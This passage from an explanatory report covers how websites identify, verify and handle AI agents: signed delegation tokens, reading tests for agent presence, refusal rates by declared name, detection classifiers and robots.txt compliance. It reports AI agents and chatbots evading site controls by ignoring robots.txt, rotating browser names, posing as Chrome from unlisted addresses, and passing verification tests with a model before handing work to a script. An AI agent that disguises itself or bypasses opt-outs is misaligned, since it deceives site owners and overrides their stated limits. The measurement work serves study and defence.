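2. The shop checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it trusts the wallet company. It confirms that the token names this shop and this agent, and that the total of $148 is within the limit.
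3. The shop's payment provider charges the user's card $148.
4. The shop sends back a receipt with the order number, the total and the reference `grant-8841`. The wallet company can compare the receipt with the grant and show both to the user.

OIDC-A covers the grant and the token but doesn't define a receipt, so the shop and the wallet company would have to agree on a format for one. They would also have to agree on what each constraint means. For example, if a $12 delivery charge brought the total to $151, the shop would need to know whether the user's limit included delivery.

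A signed spending limit also doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. If the token named no shop, the agent could use it at two shops. Each would see a valid $148 order, but the user would pay $296. Naming one shop in the token prevents this, provided that shop records which grants it has already used. If a limit covers several shops, someone has to keep a running total.

A card network or the user's bank is well placed to do that, because every card payment passes through it. This is one advantage of building delegation into a payment scheme such as Visa's or Mastercard's. A merchant that accepts the wallet company's token relies on that company to have recorded the user's approval correctly, just as a merchant in Visa's scheme relies on Visa's approval of agents.

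Example AI's agent might also pass the checkout to a second agent. OIDC-A can record this as a chain of grants. The shop has to check that the grants are in order, that it trusts each issuer, and that each grant's recipient issued the next one. No agent may pass on permissions it doesn't have. If the shop enforces the constraints from every grant, the user's $150 limit still applies even if the second grant allows $200. But OIDC-A makes the chain optional and does not require a separate signature for each grant. Without those signatures, the shop relies on the last server to report the earlier grants accurately.

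The server can tie each token to a key the agent holds, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

Tokens can also reveal a lot about the user. If `user-5512` appears in every token, shops can combine their records of her purchases. Nagabhushanaradhya warns about this tracking and advises including only the information needed for the decision. Yet OIDC-A always requires an identifier for the person or agent that made the grant. It also requires the model's name, which a shop selling grinders has little reason to know, and the name is only as reliable as the server's check of it.

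### Testing for a language model

A script that uses an agent's signed identity can send a service thousands of junk submissions with almost no effort, while the people or agents who read them spend time or computing power on each one. *Proof-of-Agentness* therefore proposes a test for whether a language model is taking part, much as a CAPTCHA tests for a person.

The service keeps a private collection of story templates with matching questions. For each test, it fills a template with random facts and uses ordinary code to compute the answer from them. It sends the client only the story and the question. A story might describe deliveries to four warehouses and later correct one of the deliveries, and the question might ask which warehouse has the most stock. The client has to work this out from several hundred words of text, but the service only has to compare the client's short answer with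 its own.

Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), and individual models scored between 85% and 100%. Two scripts that used keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per test, and their median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The service took less than a millisecond to create a test and check the answer.

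A script with a 21% success rate has a 69% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, if each attempt is independent (1 − 0.79⁵). Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance to about 0.9%, but the weakest of the eight models would then pass only 61% of the time. An attacker who collected enough stories could also work out the templates and write a better script, so the service would have to replace the templates regularly.

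A more basic weakness is that a client can use a model to pass the test and then let a script do everything else. If one pass allows 1,000 submissions, the test adds fewer than two tokens per submission. More frequent tests would increase the burden on attackers, but also on honest agents.

The researchers also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour. They recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, six configurations of ordinary bots and three of AI agents. Four classifiers identified the type of visitor correctly in 95.8% of test visits on average, and one made no mistakes in 600. The shopping task in the test was new to the classifiers, but the three agents were the same as in training, so the results don't show how well the method would recognise an unfamiliar agent. A script could also imitate some of the behaviour that distinguishes agents, such as their longer pauses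 between requests.

*Proof-of-Agentness* combines this evidence into a score from 0 to 100, and gives 100 to any client that either passes the reading test or presents a verified agent declaration. A script with an agent's signed identity would therefore score 100 without taking the test. A service worried about such scripts should require both the test and the declaration.

### Keeping people out as well as scripts

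Some services are only for agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote. Such services might want to exclude people who pretend to be agents. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a timed reading test for this purpose. The client has to answer questions about three texts, with 15 seconds for each. The second and third texts refer to earlier ones, so the client has to remember what it has read.

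The time limit is far too short for a person to read the texts, which average 682 tokens. People read about five tokens a second. Adding 0.35 seconds for a decision and about 11 seconds to type a ten-token answer gives at least 148 seconds per round (682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9). This assumes that the person reads the text, but someone could skip that step by quickly pasting it into a chatbot. The researchers argue that any human involvement would still take too long, but they didn't test this. Their human times come from a simulation, and they ruled out scripts by argument, without trying any.

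The researchers tested one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in 20 sessions. It took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. The paper reports 18 successful sessions, but this counts only whether the agent was fast enough, and some sessions ended early because of wrong answers. The researchers recorded 47 rounds in total, so if every session had at least one round, no more than 13 could have reached the third and final round (20 + 2 × 13 = 46). At least seven of the 20 sessions therefore failed before the final round, a high failure rate for a test meant to admit capable agents.

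### Costs, trusted parties and current use

The four kinds of evidence differ in the resources they require and in whom the verifier has to trust. The reading tests are the only ones a service can run without relying on a third party.

| Claim and scheme | Main costs | New party to trust | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: ANS | A domain, two certificates and a new registration for each software change | The registration authority, the private certificate issuer and the log's operator | Draft specifications, a registry run by GoDaddy and support in one other agent directory |
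| Capabilities: AgentDID | About $0.88 to register, the issuer's tests, and about 13.5 seconds for a full check | The issuer that tests the agent | A research prototype on a test network |
| User's authority: OIDC-A | The user's approval, and an agreement between server and shop on what each limit means | The server that records the approval | One author's proposal |
| User's authority: card schemes | Changes to the merchant's checkout and the card network's vetting of agents | The card network | Visa and Mastercard have built schemes |
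| Presence of a model: reading tests | About 1,650 tokens and a few seconds for each *Proof-of-Agentness* test | None, if the service runs its own test | Research prototypes |

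## Deciding how to treat declared, unverified and disguised agents

After the grinder shop checks a caller's name, it still has to decide how to handle the request. It can serve the page, limit the number of requests, charge for access, ask for a signature or refuse. Reyzelman (2026) points out in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents shows a site who is calling, but not whether to grant them access.

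### The shop's options

This is one reasonable policy for a shop that wants to sell to agents' users.

| Caller | Product pages | Checkout | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agent | Serve, with a limit for each operator | Ask for a fresh signature and evidence of the user's permission | The shop can keep a record under a name that others can't easily use |
| Declared agent with an unconfirmed name | Serve at a low rate and invite a signature | Ask for a signature or a customer login | The caller may be a small operator with no addresses of its own |
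| Declared agent with a contradicted name | Refuse | Refuse | The caller is probably an impostor, though the operator's address list may have gaps |
| No declaration, but signs of automation | Serve like any browser | Ask for an extra confirmation of the payment | The caller may be a customer's assistant, a fraudster or a person with unusual software |

The policy is stricter at the checkout because the shop can lose a grinder to a fraudulent order, while serving a page to the wrong caller does very little harm.

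A rate limit works best when it applies to the person causing the trouble. If one ChatGPT user tells an agent to check a shop's stock every second, a limit on all ChatGPT-User requests also slows the shop's other customers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this difficulty, noting that agents act for millions of people but sites see only the intermediary. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent. Hashing an account's identifier produces a string that lets a shop recognise the account again without seeing the identifier. If every site received the same string, sites could combine their records of that person's visits, so a different string for each site would protect users better.

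Charging agents for access suits a publisher better than a shop, which wants agents to read its product pages. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that Cloudflare has announced a tool that would let sites charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for web pages, datasets and other services. Asking for a signature adds almost no work for an agent that can already sign, and unlike a refusal, it gives an honest agent a way in. But few agents sign their requests yet, so a shop that requires signatures for product pages will lose some sales.

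A site can also refuse an agent because of its purpose, even if the agent has proved its identity. In July 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced separate controls for three classes of AI bot: Search, Agent and Training. The Agent class covers bots that act in real time for a person, including chat fetchers and agents that operate a browser. A site can block each class everywhere, only on pages with ads, or not at all. By default, domains that join from 15 September block Agent and Training bots on pages with ads (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). Cloudflare reasons that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. The grinder shop carries no ads, so this default would not affect it, but a grinder review site funded by advertising might refuse the same agent.

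Rules based on a crawler's purpose are hard to apply when the crawler has several purposes. Googlebot, for example, would have fallen under the strictest setting that applied to any of its uses. On the day the defaults changed, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and controls that let a site stay in search results while disallowing AI training.

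### Requesting the same page under different names

Chen and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT-User with a browser was part of a larger experiment. In October 2026 they requested pages from the top 10,000 domains on Tranco, a public ranking of popular sites, as Chrome and under 15 other identities. Their client copied Chrome's network behaviour throughout, so in nearly every comparison only the User-Agent string changed.

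For each page, the client made its first and last requests as Chrome. It made the others, including a third as Chrome, in random order in between. The researchers counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded, which excluded sites that were down or blocked the researchers' network altogether. The third Chrome request was a control, since sites had no reason to treat it differently from the other two, and only 0.2% of sites refused it.

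Of the 10,000 domains, 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome, and the campus test covered 19,678 pages. The researchers merged national versions of the same site and dropped sites without a valid comparison, which left 4,705 sites. They tested up to three pages per site and counted the site as refusing a name if any of those pages refused it. Refusals included error codes, timeouts and pages that challenged the client to prove it was human, but 82% of the refusals of AI names were standard 403 "forbidden" responses, and another 3.9% were requests for payment.

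| Name in the request | Campus network | Home connection | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| python-requests, a programming library | 23.1% | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
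| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 22.7% | 13.9% |

The home and data-centre figures cover only the homepages of a smaller sample, so some of the difference from the campus figures may come from the choice of pages. When the researchers repeated the campus requests four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred.

The Firefox result shows that sites weren't simply reacting to any change in the string. Far fewer sites refused the unknown bot, whose name indicated automation but no vendor, than refused ChatGPT-User. Most refusals of ChatGPT-User therefore seem to depend on sites recognising the name. They don't show a particular hostility to AI, because sites refused the false Googlebot about as often.

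Popular shops were stricter than average. Among e-commerce sites in the top 10,000, 29.3% refused the on-demand fetchers, compared with 11.5% of software and documentation sites. The grinder shop is more likely to resemble the e-commerce sites in a second sample, ranked between 10,000 and one million. Of those, 13.2% refused the fetchers. Across all sites in that sample, between 7.8% and 10.9% refused each fetcher, but about a fifth refused the training crawlers.

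### Where the refusals come from

Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests that many rules there target automation in general. Only 0.9% of the sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot, while 27% refused ChatGPT-User, so the rules there must depend mainly on known bot names.

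These rules rarely match what the sites publish. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals of on-demand fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow those fetchers. A shop owner checking whether the shop turns away ChatGPT's users should therefore look at the CDN's settings as well as robots.txt. The owner may have chosen those settings or left them at their defaults.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that also varied only the User-Agent string. It found that reputable news sites' robots.txt rules did correlate with their treatment of AI crawlers. This can be consistent with Chen and colleagues' data, in which about 7% of sites disallowed the fetchers and 62% of those served them anyway. At those rates, 70 of every 1,000 sites disallow a fetcher, and about 27 of those refuse it. If 200 of the 1,000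 sites refused it in total, the other 173 refusals would come from the 930 sites that don't disallow it. Sites that disallow the fetcher would then be about twice as likely to refuse it (38% against 19%), even though most refusals would come from sites that don't.

Chen and colleagues tested how sites treat an agent that can prove its name. They used Anthropic's own fetcher to try to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to their unverified copy of Claude-User. The fetcher sent the same name from an address on Anthropic's published list and received 77% of the pages. It declined to retrieve another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. The fetcher therefore received about 90% of the pages it tried to retrieve (139 of 155). Most of the sites seem to have refused the copy because they could not verify its name, not because they objected to Claude's users.

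### Serving agents a different page

A site can also accept an agent's request but send it different content from what a person would see, a practice called cloaking. The agent's user is unlikely to notice. In the campus test, 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered the page, depending on the AI name, but 2.9% also altered it for the unknown bot. Many of the changes were harmless, such as a simpler page for clients that don't run scripts.

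Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Three were documentation sites, and the fourth was a major news publisher that answered requests using any AI name with a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which neither browsers nor Googlebot received. The researchers' detector found 97% of the changes they planted in test pages, but it checks only text, so it would miss a changed image.

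Refusals were much more common and harmed users' answers more. The researchers gave six language models either the browser's copy or the agent's copy of a page and asked them to summarise it and answer a question about it. When the site had refused the agent, a second model judged the answers from the two copies materially different 83 to 100 percentage points more often than answers from two browser copies of the same page. If the shop refuses the user's agent, she may get a poor answer about the grinder without learning why.

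### The spoofing dividend

Chen and colleagues define the spoofing dividend as the share of the refusals an agent receives that disappear when the same client claims to be Chrome. They count a site as refusing the agent if it serves a full Chrome browser on the campus network, which stands in for a person, but doesn't serve the agent, whatever the reason. The refusal rates in the table can't be used to calculate the dividend because they count only sites that had served the client when it claimed to be Chrome, so all those refusals would disappear by definition.

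Suppose an agent using an AI name from the campus network meets 100 such refusals. It then repeats the requests under Chrome's name and changes nothing else. The measured dividend was 61%, so 61 of the sites serve the page and 39 still refuse. Those 39 refuse for a reason other than the name, such as the client not being a full browser. On the home connection the dividend was 69%, so 69 sites would serve the page and 31 would still refuse.

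Another study of the top 10,000 sites confirms that the client affects blocking independently of the name it declares. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found that 15.2% of sites blocked Chromium when it ran without a visible window, while 6.8% to 7.2% blocked each of the three other browser set-ups.

Because of the dividend, a rule meant to keep out impostors also gives an honest agent without a verifiable address a reason to stop declaring itself. If the agent drops its name, the shop still receives its requests but can no longer limit or block it by name. Chen and colleagues link this incentive to Cloudflare's accusation that Perplexity had switched to an ordinary browser's name.

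The 61% figure probably overstates the incentive for a new operator. A start-up would give its agent its own unfamiliar name rather than ChatGPT-User, so the closest match in the study is the unknown bot. In the researchers' statistical model, an AI vendor's name raised the chance of refusal by 8.3 to 18.1 percentage points, while the unknown bot's name raised it by only 3.0 points. The incentive is strongest for an agent that uses a well-known name from an unlisted address, for example because it runs on the user's own computer. It may also be strong for agents that keep the default name of a common programming tool, since 23.1% of sites refused python-requests.

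### Whether signatures would remove the incentive

Chen and colleagues conclude that signed requests are the remedy, because any operator could then prove its identity without owning a block of IP addresses. An August draft of the signing protocol, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), likewise says the mechanism should work for small and large agents.

The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The researchers tested only Anthropic's fetcher, which proved its identity by IP address, during one week in October. They left signed requests to future work. The fetcher also used different client software from their copy and had Anthropic's reputation behind it. Even with a valid signature, a start-up's agent would be unknown to most sites, and a site might still refuse it.

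A signature can help only where someone checks it and accepts the result. Most of the refusals came from sites that use Cloudflare or Akamai. Both companies check signatures, but a small operator would first have to register with Cloudflare.

Sites that don't want AI agents can more easily block the ones that prove their identity. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and sent seven agents to their test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, the one agent on its list of verified bots, and the other six completed their tasks. The researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it identified itself.

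Signatures would therefore probably remove many refusals aimed at impostors, which seem to be the majority in the Anthropic test. They would not remove refusals based on an agent's purpose. A better experiment would send the same agent from the same unlisted address with and without a signature, for both a famous operator and an unknown one.

### Recognising agents that declare nothing

With a disguised agent, the shop can only look for signs of automation. To test how well such signs work, Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded each visitor's browser settings (such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores) and behaviour (typing, scrolling and mouse use). Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or write in a forum. For comparison, 56 students made 546 visits to do the same tasks on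 their own computers.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. It labeled each visit as human or as one of the seven agents. The F1 scores below combine the share of a label's uses that were correct with the share of its true cases that the classifier found. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Browser settings only | Behaviour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
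| Tasks seen in training | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Forum, not seen in training | Not tested | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking, not seen in training | Not tested | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping, not seen in training | Not tested | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Using behaviour, the classifier separated the visitors almost perfectly on familiar tasks, but much less well on a new one. A real shop's pages would be new to it, so the lower rows better indicate how it would perform there. The combined scores on new tasks may still be too high, because the local agents ran on a few laboratory computers while the students used their own, and the classifier could partly have learned to recognise the laboratory's machines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents and people could share browser settings in practice, although none did in their data.

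The classifier can also recognize only the seven agents in the study, so it would have to label an eighth as human or as one of the seven. The human visitors were all students at one university, and older people or people who use assistive software may type and scroll quite differently. Agents change with each update, so a shop would have to keep collecting new examples.

Three other studies report similar accuracy, with similar limits. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) identified the visitor's software correctly in 99.3% of visits using both network and browser signals, but in only 80.6% using network signals alone. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to tell apart by network signals because they share the user's connection and often the user's browser.

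Recognition also takes time. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on complete visits by six agents and 30 people, but an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. The performance of Wang and colleagues' combined classifier levelled off after about a minute. By then the shop has served several pages, so recognition is more useful at the checkout than on arrival.

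A more basic problem is that many existing detectors can label a visitor only as human or bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors, and three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. When the researchers added a third label for agents, the retrained detectors found every agent session. That result probably overstates the accuracy a shop could expect. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the only agent, Claude, carried out ordinary web tasks, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

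Even a correct label gives the shop less information than a declaration. It might show that the visitor is Comet, but not who is using Comet or what that person has allowed it to do. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that a web page can also identify an agent's underlying model from its actions on the page. The pattern of actions is specific to a combination of model and browser software, so it may not hold when either changes.

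Small error rates matter because agents are still rare. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors in the proportions that Packer found: 20 agents, 4,400 other bots and 5,580 people. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the people, it flags 56 people and at most 20 agents. Wang and colleagues' test can't rule out a higher rate, because it included only about 109 human visits. A detector that made no mistakes on those could still wrongly flag 2.7% of people (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 150 people at this shop.

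A shop that blocked every flagged visitor could therefore turn away more people than agents. It would do better to ask flagged visitors to confirm the payment with their bank. A person wrongly flagged would lose a few seconds, and an agent could ask its user to approve the purchase.

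## What robots.txt shows about voluntary compliance

Site owners have used robots.txt to give bots instructions since 1994, and the IETF published its format as RFC 9309 in 2022. Robots.txt is the longest-running test of a system in which a bot supplies its own name and its operator decides whether it obeys the rule for that name.

### How the file works

Suppose the grinder shop wants to keep its customers' reviews out of OpenAI's training data, apart from one summary page. It puts a text file at shop.test/robots.txt with three lines:

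```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/summary
```

The first line names OpenAI's training crawler, and the other two are its rules. GPTBot should download the file before it requests any other page, and look for rules under its own name. If it finds none, it should follow the rules marked `*`, which cover every bot the file doesn't name. It then compares each page's path with the rules. The longest matching rule applies, so GPTBot may fetch the summary but should not fetch the other reviews.

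All of this happens in GPTBot's own software. The shop's server would send a review to any client that requested it, including GPTBot. Under *RFC 9309*, crawlers are "requested to honor" the robots.txt rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

A bot has to recognise itself in robots.txt and then choose to obey. A scraper that calls itself Chrome avoids the first step, and nothing on the server forces it to obey.

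Site owners also have to know which bot names to list. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that the share of reputable news sites disallowing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. These sites named 15.5 AI bots on average, and their owners have to add each new bot once they learn it exists. Such lists are less common elsewhere. *State of Web Access 2026*, by Zyte, which sells web scraping, found a valid robots.txt on 75.8% of 11,100 popular landing pages, but only 30.7% of those files named specific bots.

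Disallowing some crawlers would do a site more harm than good. According to Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*, almost no site disallows Googlebot completely, probably because Google's search results bring so many visitors.

### Which rules bots obey

The Duke University researchers who looked for false Googlebots in the university's logs also tested how bots respond to different rules. In early 2025 they used four versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. The first allowed nearly everything. The second specified a 30-second delay between requests, the third limited most bots to one folder, and the fourth banned most bots from the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mainly from search engines.

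The researchers then calculated how much of each bot's activity complied with each rule. Under the full ban, a bot was allowed to request only robots.txt.

| Bot | 30-second wait | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
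| Chrome without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Across all bots, average compliance was 62% for the rule to wait 30 seconds between requests, 31% for the folder rule and 26% for the ban. The researchers conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But the 62% partly reflects how fast bots normally work, since many already waited that long before the site asked them to. ChatGPT-User did so slightly less often under the rule than before it.

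The full ban is a better test of compliance, because few bots would request only robots.txt by chance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bots clearly changed their behaviour in response, but PerplexityBot's score of 20% was no better than before the ban.

Some apparent noncompliance may have innocent causes. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, so some bots may have followed an old version. That could explain ChatGPT-User's poor score on the folder rule. Spoofers may also have lowered the scores of the bots they imitated. The experiment covered a single site, but its results for the best-known crawlers agree with *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which found that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt.

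### TollBit's counts of bypassed rules

The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells them a paywall for AI agents. It counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass. TollBit reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests bypassed explicit rules in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% did in the second quarter of 2025. By the last quarter of 2025, the rate was 30% overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

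These percentages depend on sites' rules as well as bots' behaviour. Suppose a fetcher ignores robots.txt completely. If publishers disallow 10% of the pages it requests, its bypass rate is 10%. If they add rules until 42% of those pages are disallowed, the rate rises to 42%, although the fetcher has not changed.

New rules probably explain only part of the ninefold rise in the overall rate, since many news sites already disallowed AI crawlers in 2024. A shift from training crawlers to on-demand fetchers may explain another part. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, TollBit saw training crawls fall by about 15% and requests from on-demand fetchers rise by about 33%. The Duke results suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obey a full ban, so this shift could raise the overall rate even if no bot became less compliant.

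TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. This doesn't show that compliance has improved since late 2025, because the 30% for that period covered all kinds of AI bot and was not limited to Europe. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them.

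Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that bots ignored robots.txt rules nearly three times as often at the median European site as at the median North American one. The sample contained 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit's co-founder suggested that the gap exists because AI companies want text in more languages. The mix of publishers who use TollBit could also explain it, and both groups may have joined because AI bots were already a problem for them.

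A low bypass count can also mislead. Only 9% of European sites in the report disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that a bot can't bypass a rule that no site has written, so a new fetcher may have few recorded bypasses simply because it is little known.

### Whether a user's request counts as crawling

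Several operators would reject TollBit's definition of a bypass, because they don't think robots.txt applies when a user has just asked for something.

| Fetcher | Operator's stated position on robots.txt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" because a user starts the action |
| Perplexity-User | Generally ignores the file |
| Google-Agent | Generally ignores the file |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | May ignore the file when a user supplies the link |
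| Claude-User | Respects the file |

The operators base their argument on a comparison with browsers. When a person clicks a link, the browser loads the page without reading robots.txt, and an assistant that opens the page for that person arguably does the same job. RFC 9309 can support either side. Its example is search engine crawlers, which follow links from page to page to build an index, and an on-demand fetcher doesn't work that way. But it also defines crawlers broadly as "automated clients", which includes fetchers.

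The comparison is strongest when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary. It is weaker when she asks which grinder to buy and the assistant chooses twenty pages she has never heard of. In both cases the publisher may lose a reader who would have seen its ads, and publishers often write the rule to prevent that loss.

OpenAI hasn't always stated this position so clearly. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the bots that robots.txt could control until 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed that wording. TollBit's 42% covers October to December, so for three-quarters of that period publishers had reason to expect ChatGPT-User to obey robots.txt. ChatGPT-User had obeyed Duke's full ban earlier that year.

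An on-demand fetcher can respect a site's opt-out, as Anthropic's did in Chen and colleagues' test. Anthropic's users then get less complete answers than they might from a competitor.

A publisher that disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User in robots.txt disappears from ChatGPT's search answers but may still receive visits from ChatGPT-User. OAI-SearchBot determines which sites appear in those answers, and it is one of the crawlers that OpenAI promises advertisers will stop immediately when robots.txt disallows them. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land.

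### Following a page from the site to the chatbot

A site's log shows which names bots used, but not where the content went. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim et al., 2026) traced the content by giving each visitor different facts. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks. When a new visitor arrived, the server filled the blanks with random values and recorded who had received them. For example, Googlebot might get a page on which Alice comes from New York, while a visitor calling itself Chrome gets one on which she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later says that Alice comes from Los Angeles, its information probably came through the second visitor.

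The sites stayed open to all bots for two months before the researchers asked 22 chatbots about each site. Over the whole experiment, the sites received 4,042 visitors, counting each combination of User-Agent string and network as one visitor. The researchers counted a match only if a chatbot repeated at least two facts given to the same visitor, since a single repeated fact could be a coincidence. By this standard, 18 of the chatbots matched at least one visitor.

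Nine chatbots returned facts that the sites had served to bots that the chatbots' own companies publicly declare. Half of the 18 chatbots returned facts served to another company's search crawler. For example, Claude returned facts served to Brave's crawler, and Perplexity returned facts served to Googlebot. The Googlebot requests came from Google's network, so the chatbots that returned those facts had probably used search results instead of imitating Googlebot.

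Six chatbots (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) returned facts given to visitors with ordinary browser names. Kimi's facts had been given to visitors using many browser names, and the researchers infer that it rotates through them, possibly to avoid detection. The method can't show who sent these requests. A chatbot company might have sent them itself or bought the text from a scraping service. In either case, a robots.txt rule against the company's declared bot would not have stopped them.

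Seiden and colleagues next took ten of the sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that banned all bots. They repeated their questions one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned facts from both groups of sites. Only Duck.ai stopped returning facts from either group.

The answers about the offline sites must have come from stored copies, as there was nothing left to fetch. Stored copies could also explain the answers about the banned sites, because bots had visited those sites before the ban. So the experiment doesn't prove that any bot broke the rule.

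The results for IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova are harder to interpret. All three returned facts from the banned sites but not from the offline ones. Their bots may have ignored the ban and fetched the pages again, or the chatbots may have used stored copies only after checking that a site was still up. The answers would have shown which happened if the server had given new facts on every visit, but it gave returning visitors the same facts as before.

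The grinder shop should write its rules before publishing the reviews, because a later ban won't remove copies that have already been made. A ban on AI companies' bots also doesn't cover copies that a search engine passes on. To prevent that, the shop might have to leave Google's search results, which few shops could do without.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Testing on new sites avoids the problem of old copies. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that it had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity switched to a User-Agent string for Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside its published ranges.

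Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler.

The second argument, if correct, would explain why Perplexity ignored the file, but not why an assistant with a legitimate reason to visit would need to call itself Chrome. The first is harder for an outsider to settle, because customers of a rented-browser service can look alike to the sites they visit. The results from Cloudflare's new domains are strong evidence that Perplexity obtained pages despite the ban, but weaker evidence that all the disguised traffic Cloudflare saw elsewhere came from Perplexity.

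Perplexity had faced a similar complaint before, when WIRED found that Perplexity could reconstruct an article that robots.txt should have kept from it, according to Press Gazette's *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies*. Perplexity later said that it respects robots.txt and uses only outside companies that do the same. That statement is consistent with its current documentation only if it doesn't cover Perplexity-User.

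In Seiden and colleagues' spring 2026 experiment, Perplexity's answers contained none of the facts served to visitors that identified themselves as browsers. This is mild evidence that Perplexity does not disguise its bots as browsers, but the test sites had allowed every bot for two months, so Perplexity had no reason to disguise itself there.

### What current products disclose

Six agents in the latest AI Agent Index have browser-like names, so a site has no distinctive name to put in a robots.txt rule for any of them.

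Newer personal agents are not much easier to name. At the end of October, Meta still hadn't announced that it signs some of Muse's requests. OpenAI describes ChatGPT-User as the name for certain user actions in ChatGPT and Custom GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. OpenAI doesn't mention Dots, its personal agents, in that description, so a shop can't tell from it whether a rule for ChatGPT-User would cover them.

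Not every browser name is deceptive. Perplexity's Comet is a real browser based on the same code as Chrome, and TollBit accepts that its Chrome-like string is technically correct. But a site still can't tell from the string whether a person or an agent is controlling the browser.

Commercial scraping services disguise themselves more deliberately. For *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026), TollBit bought top-tier subscriptions to several of them and pointed them at its own server. None fetched robots.txt before requesting the page, and all presented themselves as current versions of Chrome. One sent requests from at least ten addresses within a second. TollBit doesn't list the services it tested or say how many there were, and it profits from publishers' worries about them. But another publisher could repeat the test with a server and a few subscriptions.

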